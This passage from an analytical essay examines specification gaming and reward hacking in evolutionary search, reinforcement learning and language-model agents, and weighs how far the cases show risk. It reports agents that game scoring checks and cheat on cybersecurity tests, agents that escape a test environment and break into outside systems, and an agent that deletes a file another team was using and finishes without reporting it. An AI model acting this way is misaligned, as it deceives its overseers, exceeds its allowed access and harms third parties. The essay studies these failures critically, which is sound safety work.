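| Third | 94% | 43% |

A detector that selection acts on can therefore have a lower detection rate in use than it had on a fixed set of examples. The same applies to human judgement. Dharna and colleagues include a case in which a system got past human oversight on a physical manipulation task.

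One remedy is to audit a sample of candidates without ever letting the results decide which ones reproduce, so that the detection rate stays close to what it was at the start. However, an exploit can then come to dominate the population during the run. The separation also weakens if the researcher keeps changing the settings and rerunning until a winner passes the audit, because this is a slower form of selection.

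Rotating several audits makes evasion harder. If one of three audits, chosen at random, screens the whole population in each generation, an exploit that only one of them can catch has a (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent, chance of lasting ten generations. Running all three every time would catch it at once, so rotation mainly saves work. It helps more when the later audits are new, because the population has not yet been selected to evade them. It cannot catch an exploit that evades all the audits.

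Repairing the evaluator removes the reward for the exploit. This works best when the repair is an exact check, such as the one Poudel and colleagues added to count the tokens a policy keeps. A comment claiming that the code is sound can't change a count, so exact checks belong inside the evaluator, and it makes sense to keep at least one judgement-based audit outside it.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system like AlphaEvolve, says that users have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand. They usually do this by repairing the evaluator repeatedly, and they may never succeed. One mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Each repair also needs a new audit, as Krčah's somersaulting poles showed.

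## What the cases do and do not show about risk

Dharna and colleagues mention Sims's falling creatures in a discussion that goes on to AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. The creatures never hurt anyone, so linking them to the risks of such systems requires an argument, and the strength of that argument depends on which risk it concerns.

### Four different risks

In most of these cases the worst outcome was a false research result. GenProg's reported count of 55 repairs stood for three years before Qi and colleagues published their recount. False results can also distort estimates of what AI systems can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 language models 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published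 solution. The models therefore passed without cheating 26.1 per cent of the time (41.5 × (1 − 0.371)).

A controller can also fail outside the conditions in which it evolved. Feldt's aircraft brake controller scored almost perfectly in simulation but would have applied destructive force on a real carrier. Such a controller can do that kind of harm only if somebody installs it without further testing.

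A test can also miss something that a system is able to do. When Ecarlat and colleagues locked their robot arm's gripper, the arm used the box to force it open. Ofria's organisms replicated faster outside his test than in it. Neither ability was dangerous, but an engineer who disabled a dangerous function could also wrongly assume that the system could no longer perform it.

The fourth risk is physical damage that occurs because nobody wrote down a constraint. None of the evolved controllers described so far is a good example, since most ran in simulation or on small robots and cheap chips.

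### A fusion controller that strained the reactor

The best physical example comes from reinforcement learning, not evolution, and involves a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to confine plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. Martin Riedmiller and other researchers worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne to train a neural network to control the coils. Physicists there had spent years perfecting their own controllers and doubted that a network could match them. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Riedmiller recalls the physicists' awe when the first agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

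The agent had used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and the new agent managed the plasma without the strain.

The reward was accurate about the plasma but did not account for wear on the machine. An engineer would have avoided those coils without being told. Taking them away from the controller was more reliable than penalising strain, which would have required measuring the strain and deciding how much was acceptable. This fix works only if the controller can do without the coils.

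Dharna and colleagues conclude that the most critical safety failures often come from assumptions people forget to write down. The tokamak case shows how this can happen, but it was a single near miss, caught by people who knew the machine well, so it can't show that this happens often.

### From imperfect scores to advanced AI

Dharna and colleagues argue, roughly, that people can rarely specify everything they want, so scores are imperfect, and a more capable search finds more of the flaws. They argue that the resulting harm grows with what the system can affect.

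The claim about scores is the easiest to defend, though it has exceptions. A computer can check a cap set exactly, and Hodjat's team could test every input to their multiplexer. But designers often use an imperfect score because the perfect one would reward too few attempts to guide the search. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, for example, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore reward points instead, and agents collect points by killing monsters near the entrance.

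### Whether stronger search finds more flaws

Martin Klissarov and colleagues tried a different substitute for winning. In *Motif* (2023), they had a language model compare pairs of messages from the game. The model ranked a message about a staircase above "It's solid stone", for example, because a staircase suggests progress. They turned these rankings into a reward and trained an agent with it.

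One of the agent's tasks was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down whom earlier methods had often failed to reach. According to Dharna and colleagues, the new agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, more often than any earlier method, but without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

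A simplified calculation shows why this worked so often. Suppose one monster stays beside the agent and takes on one of 400 appearances at random each turn. The chance that it has looked like the Oracle at least once after T turns is

1 − (1 − 1/400)ᵀ

which is about 53 per cent after 300 turns and 92 per cent after 1,000. Once it has eaten the mold, the agent only has to survive and wait.

Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers speculated that the language model's preferences made the agent explore more thoroughly and find rarer features of the game. This explanation fits the claim that stronger search finds more flaws, but nobody tested it, and this is only one case.

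A case from *Minecraft* suggests the opposite. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents on videos of people playing, then rewarded them for obtaining useful items. One agent learned to click on a recipe and close the window too early. This put the item in its inventory and earned the reward, although the agent had not made the item and couldn't use it. Another agent, whose training had concentrated on the first few minutes of human games, did not do this. The researchers think it was better at real crafting, which leads to better tools and much larger rewards. An agent that can earn those rewards has a reason to drop the exploit. Stronger search may therefore find more flaws, but it keeps using only those that earn more reward than the intended strategy.

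Evidence from language models is also mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the task's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models did not try more often. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model also matters a great deal. The ability to find flaws is separate from the tendency to use them, and the argument holds only if both increase.

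### Loopholes in simulated laws

Laws resemble fitness functions in that they set thresholds and exceptions but only partly express what their authors wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find the gaps. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 came from real regulations with the later corrections removed, 20 were invented, and another 20 moved the invented ones to fictional worlds. Training worked like this:

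1. The model reads the rules, how its results will be scored, and a list of loopholes already closed.
2. It writes several plans in ordinary language.
3. A second language model turns each plan into specific actions, works out their effects and calculates a score.
4. A plan that uses a closed loophole earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans.
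5. Training makes the better plans more likely, and a new rule closes each loophole the model has used.

In one system, the task was to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. The model proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city with a stopover at the destination, getting off there, and taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city. Its plan matched nine of the ten corrections on the researchers' list.

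Liu and colleagues compared this training with other methods that produced the same number of plans, including a form of language-model-guided evolution. The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
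| One large batch of plans, no feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise their results on real rules, where reinforcement learning did best. In the fictional worlds it did worse than a batch of plans produced without learning, so the study only partly supports the idea that stronger optimisation finds more loopholes. The loopholes in the real rules were public knowledge, and the model may have read about them. That can't explain the results in the fictional worlds, where every method in the table found more than half of the loopholes.

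No real institution took part in the study. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. The study makes it plausible that a system with influence over prices, patents or taxes would find important gaps, but it doesn't show what would happen if anyone acted on the plans.

Some recent incidents are more direct evidence that harm grows with access. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,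 while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The GenProg candidate that deleted its answer files also interfered with the answers to a test, but it could only spoil one experiment.

### How much a collection of stories can prove

The most obvious objection is that these cases were selected, so they cannot show how often evolutionary optimisation produces unexpected strategies. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and the 90 submissions they received came from an unknown number of experiments. Ninety stories could have come from about 900 runs if one run in ten produces a story, or from about nine million if one in 100,000 does.

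A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, also can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. It gathers 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, and nobody knows how many uses of the agents went well. Only 6 per cent of the complaints concern reward hacking.

Lehman and colleagues present the stories as practical lessons about obstacles and how to overcome them, and as evidence that digital evolution can be creative in the way that nature is. Much of this doesn't depend on how often such cases occur. One good example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Dharna and colleagues write that a system able to reach its goal by leaving its intended limits "will do so", but that is a stronger claim than twenty-six chosen cases can support.

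### Harmless exploits, missing aims and clear instructions

Sceptics can also point out that most of the exploits did no harm and that researchers soon fixed them. This is true of nearly all the cases in the 2018 collection. The public complaints roughly fit this pattern too, as a language model rated about 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe.

But for a fix to work, somebody has to notice the problem and be able to start again, and the fix may not last. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulator. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it for ever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. Later, the seekers climbed onto boxes and surfed over the hiders' defences, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when off the ground.

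Some people see small exploits as a sign of worse to come, and Cawley (2026) quotes this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for it in language models. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The same could not happen with Krčah's somersaulting poles, which had no other behaviour for the exploit to spread to.

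A related objection is that evolved controllers have no aims beyond what selection happened to favour. A robot that rolls across the floor because rolling scores well will not resist being switched off. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *AI Finds A Way*, helped popularise the term "specification gaming", which emphasises the specification rather than motives. According to the paper, the agent often optimises its objective exactly as written, but the designers intended something else. The controller could have broken the tokamak without wanting anything. However, predictions that an AI system will deliberately hide its abilities or resist correction do need evidence about aims, which evolved circuits and creatures can't provide.

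Newer models can interpret an instruction not to cheat, which a circuit cannot, but they do not always follow it. Kouremetis found that strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating before taking it.

### What a measured rate adds

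Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which individual cases cannot show. It averages the rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

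These are some of the rates that Gray Swan and InternetUA give:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Someone collecting examples could find a striking story about any of these models, but readers could not tell from those stories that one model cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. The low rates are also evidence against the idea that an agent will always take an available shortcut.

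A rate is still only part of the risk:

expected harm = number of runs × share with an exploit × average harm per exploit

If developers cut the share of runs with an exploit from 50 to 1 per cent while the number of runs grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of runs with an exploit doubles from 500 to 1,000. AISI warns that the average exploit could also become more harmful, as more capable models find more damaging ways to cheat.

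Rates also depend heavily on how people measure them. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passes, while an audit he cites by the US standards institute NIST found it in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The two rates use different denominators, and NIST says its figures show what its tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by planting exploits that a program can recognise, but this gives a dependable count only of the planted exploits.

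None of these figures measures evolutionary search. Gray Swan counts single runs, whereas an evolutionary search selects from thousands of candidates. If each program independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being an exploit, a search that produced 1,000 programs would almost certainly produce at least one exploit and could select it as the best result.

In language-model-guided evolution, exploits may also become more common during the search, because the model's prompt contains earlier programs that scored well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. The share that cheated was 33 per cent when there was no earlier work to see and 94 per cent after agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A high-scoring exploit in a program database could have a similar effect, though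 Vaid did not study evolution.

A comparable figure for evolution would be the share of searches whose winner does not meet the intended goal. Two of Poudel and colleagues' first four searches for a memory policy produced such a winner, but the evaluators in all four lacked the same check, so they are weak evidence about evolutionary search in general.
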